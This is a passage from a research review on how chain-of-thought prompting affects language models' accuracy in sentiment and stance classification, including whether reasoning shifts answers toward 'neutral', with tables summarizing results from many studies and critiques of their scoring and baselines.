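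| Ask again, with 70% right | 95.5% | 94.6% | −0.8 |
| Leave out | 96.0% | 98.0% | +2.0 |

Published studies differ in how they score responses from which a program can't extract an answer. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, counts them as wrong. *ABCD* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions, picks a random answer for each. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, as Atreja and colleagues did. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) assigns a fixed label, "not offensive" or "not polite" depending on the task. Leaving them out is the most misleading option here because it turns a drop of almost eight points into a gain.

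Missing answers can also make reasoning look better than it is. Basu and Chakraborty report that Kimi-K2.5 classified 3% of a sample of SST-2 reviews correctly with a direct prompt and 79% with reasoning. Guessing would give about 50%. If the model was right at least half the time when it gave a label, the accuracy formula implies that at least 94% of its direct answers contained no usable label. Accuracy was 0% with stricter format instructions, and Basu and Chakraborty concluded that the model can't do the task without reasoning. But empty or cut-off replies would produce the same score, and stricter wording wouldn't necessarily fix them.

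Extraction usually works better than this. *ABCD* reports that its main rules handled about 98% of outputs for most models. But ordinary methods can still produce large errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern matching with another model's judgment of whether each answer was correct. Pattern matching understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B on multiple-choice questions by 23.8 points. None of the paper's 15 tasks was sentiment or stance classification, but an error of that size would be much larger than most differences between prompts.

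### Is a neutral answer to an ambiguous text an error?

Some texts in two-label datasets don't clearly fit either label. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives an SST-2 example whose full text is "i will be". The prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative", but ChatGPT answered "neutral" in all five attempts and explained that the fragment lacked context. "Neutral" seems like a reasonable description of the text, but it scores zero.

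How researchers build the labels can make this more common. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) kept all 11,855 sentences of the film-review treebank and rounded each sentiment score, which runs from 0 to 1, to the nearest whole number, so a sentence at 0.49 becomes negative and one at 0.51 becomes positive. SST-2, by contrast, leaves out sentences with scores near the middle.

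The $q - p$ rule can account for human disagreement. If 55% of people call a review positive and 45% call it negative, the best committed answer, "positive," matches a randomly chosen person only 55% of the time. Answering "neutral" instead lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.55, compared with nearly 1 for a review that everyone reads the same way. Accuracy measured against a single gold label does not show this difference.

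Gold labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Cruickshank and Ng describe a tweet denying a rumor that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola. The annotators labeled it neutral, although it says Essien himself had confirmed the rumor was untrue. A model that correctly answered "against" would be marked wrong.

Still, a text can contain points on both sides without being neutral. The instructions for *DynaSent* reserve "mixed" for sentences with "no clear overall sentiment", and one of their examples is labeled negative because the negative part outweighs the positive. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for most of the extra neutral answers on the abortion tweets, since the same model labeled about 37 of the 48 correctly with a direct prompt.

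One could instead set an explicit threshold for neutrality. *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023) did this for Swiss political texts, using a model trained only on texts labeled "for" or "against". It classified a text as neutral if the model's probability of "for" was close enough to one half. The cutoff depended on how much the probabilities varied across texts on the same issue, so the same probability could count as neutral on one issue and as a stance on another.

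Whether a neutral answer should count as a full error also depends on how the labels will be used. It does as much harm as a wrong label when every text needs a label, but less when a human can review the neutral cases. In the invented example, the step-by-step prompt becomes the better choice once a neutral answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a wrong label.

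## Does reasoning help or hurt sentiment classification overall?

Reasoning has no consistent effect on sentiment classification. When researchers switch it on and off in the same model, scores barely change on two-label tasks but can rise or fall by more than ten points on five-label tasks. Reasoning most clearly lowers scores on financial news with three labels. Scores improve most consistently when the prompt also tells the model what to look for, so it's hard to attribute those gains to the reasoning.

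### Reasoning switched on and off in the same model

Some recent models have a thinking mode, which makes them write out reasoning before they answer. Users can turn it off, so the same prompt can be tested with and without reasoning, which is a cleaner comparison than using two different prompts. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) tested seven such models on three datasets: IMDB film reviews with two labels, Amazon product reviews with five labels (including neutral), and GoEmotions, a set of social media comments with 27 emotion labels. The table shows how many points thinking added to the zero-shot F1 score.

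| Model | IMDB (2 labels) | Amazon (5 labels) | GoEmotions (27 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3, 2B | +0.1 | −10.2 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3, 4B | +0.5 | −6.0 | +1.1 |
| Granite 3.3, 8B | −0.9 | −2.5 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, 8B | −0.5 | +6.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3, 14B | +1.6 | +4.2 | +6.5 |
| Magistral, 24B | +2.1 | +12.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3, 32B | +0.5 | −0.7 | +6.9 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.3 |

On film reviews, five of the seven models improved slightly and none lost a full point. All seven scored above 95 with thinking on, so they are unlikely to have answered "neutral" often. On Amazon reviews, the average change was just as small, but it combines large gains and large losses. The paper gives no results for individual labels, so the causes of these changes are unclear, though a shift toward "neutral" could explain some of the losses.

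Solved examples in the prompt removed some of the gains from reasoning. Huang and Wang also compared the reasoning and non-reasoning modes using the best number of examples for each, from 0 to 50. On Amazon reviews, Magistral's gain of 12.2 points became a loss of 0.9, and the average for all seven models became a loss of 3.0. On GoEmotions, the average gain fell only from 4.3 to 3.4 points. Reasoning therefore seems most useful for telling apart many similar labels, such as disappointment and sadness.

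The paper's abstract reports a much worse result for two-label tasks, a loss of up to 19.9 points. That figure compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's base model to reason, so the comparison includes everything else that training changed. The gap also disappeared when the prompt included solved examples, and both models scored 99.3. R1 could evidently classify film reviews, so its zero-shot score of 78.0 may partly reflect answers in the wrong form or outside the label set. The paper doesn't report how many such answers there were.

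A thinking mode is not quite the same as a step-by-step instruction, and Huang and Wang's prompts asked for a brief explanation in both modes. But *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which compared seven reasoning strategies across ten models and five text classification datasets, also found no universal benefit from reasoning. Reasoning of moderate length helped, while very long reasoning made results less stable, particularly in smaller models.

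### Where the losses occur in financial news

Vamvourellis and Mehta's test shows which labels lose accuracy when a model reasons. All their prompts told the model to act as a financial expert and asked whether a headline was good or bad for a company's stock price in the short term. The model could answer "YES", "NO" or "UNKNOWN", and "UNKNOWN" counted as neutral.

Besides the direct prompt, the researchers used three others. Two told the model to think step by step before answering, for either a "short" or a "long" amount of time, and the third asked for the label first and then an explanation. Five to eight people with financial knowledge had rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the gold label. The table gives macro-F1 for the sentences on which all raters agreed and for those on which only 50–65% did.

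| Prompt | GPT-4o, all agree | GPT-4o, 50–65% | GPT-4.1, all agree | GPT-4.1, 50–65% | o3-mini, all agree | o3-mini, 50–65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.895 | 0.561 | 0.890 | 0.552 | 0.797 | 0.504 |
| Short reasoning | 0.841 | 0.548 | 0.776 | 0.504 | 0.776 | 0.482 |
| Long reasoning | 0.866 | 0.505 | 0.799 | 0.534 | 0.784 | 0.506 |
| Label, then explanation | 0.865 | 0.560 | 0.830 | 0.537 | 0.825 | 0.542 |

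Reasoning lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 even on sentences that people found easy. With short reasoning, GPT-4.1 lost 11 points on these sentences and 5 points on the most disputed ones, so ambiguous texts can't account for the whole loss. The scores of o3-mini, which reasons under every prompt, changed less.

Asking for an explanation after the label also lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though usually by less than asking for reasoning first. Atreja and colleagues found a similar drop for ChatGPT on film reviews.

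Vamvourellis and Mehta attribute the losses to overthinking, partly because macro-F1 was lowest for the longest responses. With GPT-4.1 and the long-reasoning prompt, macro-F1 fell from 0.820 for the shortest fifth of responses to 0.490 for the longest. But difficult sentences probably lead models to write more, so this doesn't show that the extra text caused the errors. GPT-4.1 also scored higher with long reasoning than with short reasoning at every level of agreement, which is evidence against the overthinking explanation.

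Some of the answers scored as errors are reasonable financial judgments. The gold labels record how people read each sentence rather than what happened to the share price. One sentence reports that an airline's passenger traffic rose by 3.2% and its capacity by 12.2%. Every rater called this positive, as did GPT-4o with the direct prompt. After short reasoning, GPT-4o answered "negative" because capacity had grown faster than demand, which could mean emptier planes. After long reasoning, it called the news mixed and answered "neutral".

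The confusion matrices show that when short reasoning changed a neutral answer to another label, the neutral answer had usually been correct. This table gives recall for each label with the direct prompt and then with short reasoning.

| Gold label | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% → 80% | 85% → 90% | 95% → 95% |
| Negative | 94% → 88% | 91% → 90% | 94% → 94% |
| Neutral | 72% → 68% | 69% → 51% | 49% → 46% |

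GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 67.2%, and neutral sentences account for the entire drop. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 74.1%, mostly because of neutral sentences. People also find it hard to tell positive from neutral. Raters agreed 75.2% of the time on that distinction, compared with 98.7% when separating positive from negative.

The prompts may have contributed to this pattern. They included an instruction to answer "UNKNOWN" if uncertain, but the model can be certain that a routine statement about a company is neutral.

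One confusion matrix in the paper's appendix offers weak evidence of a shift toward neutral. In it, GPT-4o answers "neutral" for 58.4% of sentences with the long-reasoning prompt, up from 48.8% with the direct prompt. But the matrix implies a macro-F1 of about 0.65, while the scores by level of agreement imply about 0.75, so at least one of them must be wrong.

A model can also become more cautious while still choosing a positive or negative label. *SenseAI* (2026), a dataset of model reasoning about financial news, describes a model that tended to hedge. It rated "strong revenues despite market conditions" as "Slightly Bullish" (mildly positive) rather than "Bullish". With three labels, both answers would count as positive. The reported findings don't include a direct prompt for comparison, so the reasoning may not have caused the hedging.

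More recent models can do well on this kind of data without writing any reasoning. In *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Luna correctly classified 96% of 1,000 sentences from the same financial dataset. The prompt defined every label, and the interface returned a probability for each label instead of text. It isn't clear how much of the improvement over GPT-4o comes from the model, the definitions or the choice of sentences. The choice of sentences can matter a lot. In *FinSentLLM* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 81% on the set with the lowest agreement threshold to 93% on the set where all raters agreed. GPT-5 scored slightly below GPT-4o mini, but these models differ in far more than their use of reasoning.

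### Gains from more detailed prompts

Shen and Devaraj (2026), in *Cost-effective sentiment analysis with chain-of-thought*, report an average gain of 2.5 percentage points from a method they call CoT-Sent. Their prompt takes the model through four steps:

1. List the words and phrases that indicate sentiment.
2. Consider negation, intensifiers such as "very", and contrasts such as "but".
3. Check for sarcasm, irony and implied opinions.
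4. Combine these findings into one label.

The baseline prompt is a direct request for the label. For both prompts, the researchers sampled five responses and took the most common label, so the voting doesn't explain the difference.

| Dataset | Model | Direct | CoT-Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 2 labels | GPT-4-Turbo | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| SST-2, 2 labels | Claude-3-Opus | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| SST-2, 2 labels | Gemini-1.5-Pro | 93.6% | 96.2% |
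| Chinese reviews, 2 labels | Qwen-2.5-72B | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| Chinese social media, 3 labels | GPT-4 | 76.5% | 79.8% |
| Chinese social media, 3 labels | Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.0% | 81.5% |

These results imply that, after reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo answered "neutral" for at most 2.8% of the sentences in SST-2, a two-label task. Structured reasoning therefore doesn't have to produce many neutral answers.

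However, the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of advice, because the four steps remind the model about negation and sarcasm and the baseline doesn't. That would have required two more prompts, one with only "Let's think step by step" and one with the same reminders but a request for only the label. Adding the steps one at a time raised accuracy on SST-2 at each step, but every step added both a reminder and more reasoning. The reminders probably account for a good part of the gain, since thinking alone improved Huang and Wang's two-label scores by only half a point on average. This comparison is only suggestive because the models were different.

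The paper's error analysis also doesn't match its reported accuracies. The analysis covers 200 sentences that the baseline got wrong, of which CoT-Sent corrected 30, or 15%. But the accuracies for GPT-4-Turbo imply about 95 errors in the 1,821 test sentences with the baseline and 51 with CoT-Sent, a reduction of almost half. Combining errors from several models could explain the larger total but not the low correction rate, because CoT-Sent reduced errors by more than 40% for all three models tested on SST-2.

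*Enhancing Granular Sentiment Classification with Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning helps in rating reviews from 1 to 5, but its reasoning prompt also contains keyword hints, such as "okay" and "average" for neutral reviews. A model could benefit from those hints without writing a rationale, so the improvement may not come from the reasoning.

### Reasoning in prompts with solved examples

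Earlier studies mostly found that reasoning added little once a prompt contained examples. Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. They chose laptop and restaurant reviews whose sentiment varied across several aspects of the product or meal, such as a review of a netbook with poor performance but great battery life, and asked the models for the overall sentiment.

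The standard prompts contained between 1 and 18 examples with answers. The reasoning versions also described the sentiment toward each aspect in turn, in ordinary language, symbols or both. Reasoning helped the smallest model most. With one example, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy on laptop reviews with implied sentiment rose from 24% to 62%. The 27-billion-parameter version gained 18 points on one set of restaurant reviews when given one example, but nothing when given 18 examples. Larger models often exceeded 95% without reasoning, so they had little room to improve.

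The reviews had no gold labels for overall sentiment, so Zheng and colleagues used a weighted vote among the models instead, giving more weight to models that agreed better with the available labels. "Accuracy" therefore partly measures whether the models agree with one another, and it could miss a bias they share. The researchers also wrote 100 texts with shifting emotions, and reasoning again made little difference on these.

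Zheng and colleagues then reversed the sentiments in the examples, leaving the review to be classified unchanged. On one set of laptop reviews, agreement between the largest Gemma model's original and new answers was 0.81 with four examples and 0.69 with twelve. The model evidently used the examples, and more so when there were more of them. But the conclusion that it relies primarily on them goes too far, because most answers appear to have stayed the same.

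Reasoning lowered ChatGPT's scores in a similar test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo to extract each aspect from a review and label its sentiment. With three examples in the prompt, adding reasoning lowered F1 from 69.70 to 67.24 on restaurant reviews and from 52.90 to 46.28 on laptop reviews. But an answer counted as correct only if both the aspect and the sentiment matched exactly. For "Runs real quick", the model gave the aspect as "Speed" instead of "Runs", so it got no credit for labeling the sentiment correctly. Some of the drop may therefore come from aspect extraction rather than sentiment classification.

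Weber and Reichardt (2024), in *Evaluation is all you need*, compared 15 prompts for labeling 500 tweets positive, neutral or negative, using five open models with 7 billion parameters each. One prompt asked the model to "provide some thoughts" and then give a one-word answer. The best model for that prompt reached 66% accuracy, against 69–71% for the direct prompts. When the prompt also included examples with written reasoning, the best accuracy was 71%, slightly above the 68–70% for few-shot prompts without reasoning. The loss from asking for thoughts without examples is only 15 to 25 tweets, and reporting only the best model for each prompt can hide larger effects in the other models.

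### Effects on accuracy and neutral answers

Only Vamvourellis and Mehta provide the counts needed to fill the last column below, and the share of neutral answers fell in their study. The evidence for a rise in neutral answers on sentiment tasks therefore still comes from the labels ChatGPT gave film reviews in the experiment by Atreja and colleagues. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy unless marked F1, and an empty cell means the study doesn't report the result.

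| Study | Model | Label set | Effect on accuracy | Effect on neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Wang | Seven models, thinking on or off | 2 labels | −0.9 to +2.1 (F1) | |
| Huang and Wang | Same seven models | 5 labels | −10.2 to +12.2 (F1) | |
| Huang and Wang | Same seven models | 27 emotions | −6.1 to +16.0 (F1) | |
| Vamvourellis and Mehta, short reasoning | GPT-4o | 3 labels | −3.3 | −1.5 |
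| Vamvourellis and Mehta, short reasoning | GPT-4.1 | 3 labels | −9.3 | −12.7 |
| Vamvourellis and Mehta, short reasoning | o3-mini | 3 labels | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Shen and Devaraj | Four models | 2 labels | +1.6 to +2.7 | |
| Shen and Devaraj | GPT-4, Qwen-2.5-72B | 3 labels | +2.5 to +3.3 | |
| Zheng and colleagues | Gemma-2, LLaMA-3 | Overall sentiment | Little change in larger models, gains in the smallest | |
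| Wang and colleagues, few-shot | gpt-3.5-turbo | Aspects with sentiment | −2.5 to −6.6 (F1) | |
| Weber and Reichardt, no examples | Best of five 7B models | 3 labels | −3 to −5 | |

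## Does reasoning help or hurt stance classification overall?

Reasoning tends to raise stance classification scores when the prompt also contains worked examples or steps written for the task. A step-by-step instruction on its own raises scores about as often as it lowers them. Most studies that report large gains tested prompts with such examples or steps, so the same gains may not appear with only "Let's think step by step".

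### Worked examples with reasons

One of the earliest claims that chain-of-thought prompting helps comes from Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Chain-of-thought with ChatGPT for Stance Detection on Social Media*. Their direct prompt asked ChatGPT whether a text's attitude toward a target was "favor, against or neutral". For the chain-of-thought prompt, they first had ChatGPT explain its answer for one text, then put that question, answer and explanation before each new text as an example.

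The gains were mostly small. On four SemEval targets, the worked example changed F1 by −0.3 to +2.2 points. On P-Stance, which contains tweets about three American politicians and has only favor and against as gold labels, it added 0.8 to 2.5 points. The largest gain, from 62.3 to 68.9, was on VAST, the *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* dataset of comments on many topics. Zhang and colleagues also report a much larger advantage over earlier trained models, but on the SemEval targets their direct prompt beat those models too.

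Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT labeled too many neutral abortion tweets as supportive, which is the opposite of the shift toward "neutral" that this report examines. With Chuang's direct prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo overused the neutral label. That prompt called the label "neutral-or-unclear" and defined it, while Zhang and colleagues used just the word "neutral". The label's name and definition may determine whether a model overuses it, even without reasoning.

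A single worked example may be enough. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025) tested prompts containing 1, 5 or 10 examples with reasoning on company filings and earnings calls. One example gave most of the improvement over a zero-shot prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that several examples could make ChatGPT less accurate.

These comparisons change two things, because the new prompt adds both an example and its reasoning. *Stance Reasoner* (Taranukhin, Shwartz and Milios, 2024) separated the two. Each prompt that included examples had six, two per label, about targets that didn't appear in the test. In one version the examples had only labels, and in another each had a short argument, with a premise that interprets the tweet and a conclusion about its author's stance. The full Stance Reasoner method uses examples chosen for variety, including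 a sarcastic tweet and a rhetorical question, and takes a majority vote over five responses.

The table gives results for Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The scores average F1 over "favor" and "against".

| Prompt | SemEval-2016 | Covid-19 | Company mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 46.4 | 48.5 | 65.7 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 52.4 | 53.1 | 35.1 |
| Six examples, labels only | 52.5 | 51.1 | 64.7 |
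| Six examples with reasons | 64.3 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Stance Reasoner | 65.9 | 74.6 | 73.6 |

Adding reasons to the examples raised the score by 5 to 24 points. This is good evidence that reasoning can help with stance classification, although the written reasons also show the model what the researchers mean by each label.

The step-by-step instruction had much less predictable effects. It raised Vicuna's score by about five or six points on two datasets and lowered it by 31 on the third. More "none" answers could explain that drop, because the score counts only "favor" and "against", but the paper has no confusion matrix to confirm this. The merger tweets probably don't fully explain the drop, since Beck and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B lost only 1.5 points on tweets of this kind.

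Taranukhin and colleagues write that adding chain-of-thought to the zero-shot prompt "degraded the performance". Their own SemEval averages went up, though, both for Vicuna and for the larger LLaMA 65B. (LLaMA's direct scores on the other two datasets are identical to two of its scores on single SemEval targets, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves it out.)

Results for individual targets varied even more. With the step-by-step instruction, LLaMA's score on the feminist movement rose from 31.8 to 76.2, while its score on abortion fell from 66.3 to 47.2. Vicuna's score fell on the feminist movement and rose on abortion. This variation is a reason not to generalize from Chuang's single test.

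One sample rationale from Stance Reasoner led to a neutral answer, and another led away from one. A tweet about opportunities that "only the privileged can afford" had the gold label "against" for the feminist movement. LLaMA described the tweet's author as in favor of truth and concluded that the author was neutral toward feminism. Another tweet, which praised a development at the organization Urgenda, had the gold label "none" for concern about climate change. LLaMA identified Urgenda as an organization that fights climate change and answered "favor", an answer that Taranukhin and colleagues consider correct.

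The second case suggests that reasoning helps by bringing in background knowledge. But giving the model more information doesn't seem to be enough. Nguyen and Kim, in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, added text from Wikipedia or web searches to the prompts of eight models, which usually lowered their scores. The worked examples may help mainly by showing how to infer a stance from a fact.

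A prompt can also supply the structure without examples. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Stance*, had models go through six steps:

1. Describe the context, including the topic, author and audience.
2. State the main viewpoint.
3. Analyze the tone and emotional language.
4. Compare the text with each of the three possible stances.
5. Check that the stance is consistent with the context.
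6. Choose a label.

On SemEval, this raised the average scores of four small models by 5.8 to 15.7 points. The fourth step makes the model consider "none" for every text, yet scores on "favor" and "against" still improved. But the experiment has no prompt with only the step-by-step phrase. The paper also lists settings for fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) but doesn't make clear which results depend on it.

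### The step-by-step instruction on its own

Cruickshank and Ng ran the broadest test of simply asking a model to reason. They tested ten open models, with 2.7 to 40 billion parameters, using seven kinds of prompt on six collections of tweets. For chain-of-thought, they asked the model to "think step by step and explain the stance", then asked for the label in a second call.

The fairest baseline is a direct prompt called Context Analyze because, like the chain-of-thought prompt, it names the target and defines stance classification. The table shows how many models scored higher or lower with chain-of-thought prompting than with this baseline. The counts and averages are calculated from the published F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

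| Tweets about | Models that gained | Models that lost | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 misconceptions | 7 | 3 | +0.02 |
| 2016 US election | 6 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Rumors during crises | 4 | 5 | 0.00 |
| SemEval-2016 targets | 4 | 6 | −0.05 |
| Posts that they reply to | 6 | 2 | +0.02 |
| Company mergers | 5 | 4 | −0.03 |

Reasoning made almost no difference overall. Scores rose in 32 of the 60 comparisons, fell in 24 and stayed the same in 4, with an average change of −0.01. A single model's score could still change a lot, as when UL2 20B fell from 0.68 to 0.54 on SemEval.

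Both Llama-2 chat models scored lower on all six datasets when asked to reason. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.42 to 0.28 on SemEval. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the same model gained almost 16 points on that dataset from the six steps. The two experiments differ in other ways, including their baselines, but the contrast fits the view that structure matters more than the request to reason.

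Cruickshank and Ng conclude that few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts generally work best, but for chain-of-thought this depends on which prompts it is compared with. It looks better next to their two simplest prompts, which leave out half of the task because they don't name the target. Few-shot prompts that gave labels without reasons did better than chain-of-thought in 40 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 16.

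These scores don't show how often the models answered "neutral". The prompts offered two noncommittal options, "neutral" and "unrelated", and the paper doesn't report separate results for each label.

*Stance Detection* (Burnham 2023), a practical guide for political scientists, found that chain-of-thought prompting slightly reduced performance and cost more. The test used 2,135 tweets and sentences from congressional newsletters, labeled for support of Donald Trump. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for an explanation before the label.

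| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | Cost, direct | Cost, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% | 87% | $12.52 | $38.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 77% | $0.68 | $1.26 |

Answer extraction can explain only part of this. GPT-4 followed the requested response format every time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98.8% of the time, so unreadable responses could account for at most 1.2 of the 4 points GPT-3.5 lost. A third model, Zephyr 7B, never followed the format, and Burnham judged it unsuitable for chain-of-thought prompting.

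The task appears to have had two labels, one for texts that support Trump and one for all others. If so, neutral and hostile texts shared a label, and a model that read more texts as neutral would lose points only on supportive ones. The small drop is consistent with some shift toward neutral, but we can't observe that shift directly with these labels.

*Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026) reports gains on a harder task, in which the model must identify both the targets in a text and the stance toward each. With chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen2.5-7B's stance F1 rose from 65.05 to 69.25 and DeepSeek-V3's from 70.64 to 71.06. Both models also got better at identifying targets, which may have made the stances easier to judge.

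### Five methods on fifteen models

A larger comparison shows a big advantage for prompts that contain worked reasoning. *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods for LLM-based Stance Detection* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on fifteen models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Flash. It used 14 sets of texts from SemEval, P-Stance, VAST and a collection of tweets about Covid-19 policies.

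| Method | What the model does | Calls per text | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Gives only a label | 1 | 61.7 |
| StSQA | Sees one example with a reason, then gives a reason and a label | 1 | 73.6 |
| Auto-CoT | Sees several examples of its own reasoning, then thinks step by step | 2 or more | 73.7 |
| COLA | Plays three experts, three advocates and a judge | 7 | 68.9 |
| MPRF | Follows four lines of reasoning, scores them and combines them | 12 or more | 62.9 |

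StSQA is Zhang and colleagues' method. In Auto-CoT, the phrase "Let's think step by step" first prompts the model to reason about a set of texts. A program then groups the rationales by similarity and puts one from each group into the final prompt, which ends with the same phrase. The test therefore includes the step-by-step instruction but has no score for it without examples.

The amount of reasoning alone doesn't explain which methods did better, because the two with the most elaborate reasoning, COLA and MPRF, did worse than the two with worked examples. COLA assigns one advocate to argue for each label, including "none", and MPRF reasons separately about sentiment, facts, expert views and public opinion. On every model with complete results, the better example-based method beat the better of COLA and MPRF, by an average of 6.5 points.

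The direct prompt in the newer comparison may make the gains look larger than they are. It forbids any word besides the label, and GPT-3.5 scored only 65.2 with it on P-Stance tweets about Trump. Zhang and colleagues reported 83.2 for ChatGPT on the same target with their own direct prompt. Adding their worked example raised that score by 2.5 points, but it raised the score in the newer comparison by 14.3. The model versions may differ, but the weak baseline probably accounts for much of the larger gain.

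The gains also depend on the label set. The next table averages the published scores over all fifteen models.

| Dataset | Labels in the score | Direct | StSQA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Stance | Favor, against | 76.1 | 82.2 | +6.1 |
| SemEval-2016 | Favor, against | 63.9 | 72.0 | +8.1 |
| VAST | Favor, against, none | 55.3 | 72.8 | +17.5 |
| Covid-19 policies | Favor, against, none | 49.1 | 69.8 | +20.7 |

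The worked example helped most on the datasets where the score includes the neutral label, possibly because it teaches the model when to answer "none", which a direct prompt leaves vague. This is only a guess, since Dai and colleagues publish no scores for individual labels, and it leaves open whether the direct prompt produced too many neutral answers or too few.

The printed prompts for P-Stance offer "none" as an option, although it is always wrong there, so a shift toward neutral would tend to lower scores. Auto-CoT still improved on the direct prompt for most models, which makes a large general shift unlikely with this method.

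Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception. With Auto-CoT, its score fell from 82.5 to 43.9 on Trump and from 82.3 to 43.8 on Biden, but stayed at about 77 on Sanders. Dai and colleagues don't explain the drops. Many neutral answers could cause them, since a model that took a side on only 28% of the tweets, and was always right when it did, would score about 44. A fault in answer extraction could also cause them, because the program searched the responses for label names and would find several in a long rationale.

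#### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models did better up to about 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, Auto-CoT's average rose from 68.6 at 7 billion parameters to 76.4 at 32 billion, then fell to 72.5 at 72 billion. StSQA's average rose from 66.6 to 76.0, then barely changed to 76.7. Two SemEval targets, atheism and climate change, account for nearly all of Auto-CoT's drop, so the drop doesn't show that the largest model was worse at stance classification in general.

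Dai and colleagues also tested reasoning distillation, training a smaller model on rationales from a stronger one. They compared Qwen2.5 with models of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on rationales from its reasoning model R1. Each cell gives the ordinary model's average F1 first, then the distilled model's.

| Parameters | Direct | StSQA | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 54.6 → 49.9 | 66.6 → 60.1 | 68.6 → 58.5 |
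| 14 billion | 63.0 → 65.2 | 76.3 → 73.2 | 74.2 → 69.3 |
| 32 billion | 66.3 → 62.8 | 76.0 → 75.4 | 76.4 → 75.1 |

The distilled model did better in only one of the nine comparisons. Dai and colleagues suggest that stance classification may depend more on knowledge of the world and society than on step-by-step reasoning. That seems plausible, but distillation can also change other abilities, such as following short instructions. The test didn't include R1 itself, so the result is weak evidence about large reasoning models.

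### Neutral errors with reasoning switched off

Strong models can have trouble with the neutral label even when they aren't asked to reason. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, GPT-5.6 with thinking turned off correctly labeled 74.65% of the items from ZS-CSD, a dataset of Chinese conversations. The table groups three models' errors on ZS-CSD by which two labels were confused, regardless of which label was correct.

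| Model | Favor and against | Favor and neutral | Against and neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 35 | 301 | 319 | 655 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 101 | 306 | 303 | 710 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 275 | 368 | 435 | 1,078 |

GPT-5.6 almost never mistook support for opposition. Its difficulty was deciding whether a speaker had taken a side at all.

The F1 scores for each label help to show whether it answered "neutral" too often or too rarely. If $c$ is the number of neutral items that a model got right and $e$ is the number of its errors that involve neutral, then

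$$F1_{\text{neutral}} = \frac{2c}{2c + e}$$

For GPT-5.6, $e$ is 620 and the published F1 is 0.5867, which gives $c = 440$. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $e$ is 803 and F1 is 0.6489, which gives $c = 742$. The test set must therefore contain at least 742 neutral items, and GPT-5.6 must have missed at least 302 of them. So GPT-5.6 gave at most 318 wrong neutral answers, and at most 758 neutral answers in total.

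So GPT-5.6 used "neutral" at most slightly too often. It probably used the label too rarely, because DeepSeek's model is unlikely to have found every neutral item. On a dataset like this, a moderate shift toward "neutral" could raise the score if it affected the right items.

In *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), which introduced the ZS-CSD dataset, the older GPT-3.5 scored 53.84% on neutral items but only 28.04% on items in favor. GPT-5.6 shows the opposite pattern, with an F1 of 58.67% on neutral and 82.70% on favor. The two papers may not use the same measure, but most of the improvement seems to have come from recognizing stances that people do express. A finding that GPT-3.5 defaults to "neutral" may therefore not apply to newer models.

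Neutral isn't always the hardest label. The study that tested GPT-5.6 on ZS-CSD also tested it on VAST, where every model without task-specific training scored higher on neutral than on favor or against. GPT-5.6's F1 was 82.05% for neutral, 78.25% for against and 73.95% for favor. Many of VAST's neutral examples pair a comment with an unrelated topic, and such a mismatch is probably easier to spot than a speaker who discusses the target without taking a side.

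People also draw this boundary inconsistently, partly because their background knowledge differs. Burnham describes two SemEval tweets that support the television network Univision, which had been in a dispute with Trump. Annotators labeled one as against Trump and the other as neutral. In Burnham's own data, annotators disagreed about 19.5% of the texts that mention Trump by name and 34.0% of those that don't.

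## Why would reasoning lead a model to "neutral"?

No experiment has settled this, but the written reasoning probably isn't the whole cause, because ChatGPT's neutral answers to film reviews rose even when the label came first. That points to the request for reasons, or to habits the model picked up in training. There are five main candidates:

- Weighing: the rationale lists points on both sides, and the label then summarizes the list.
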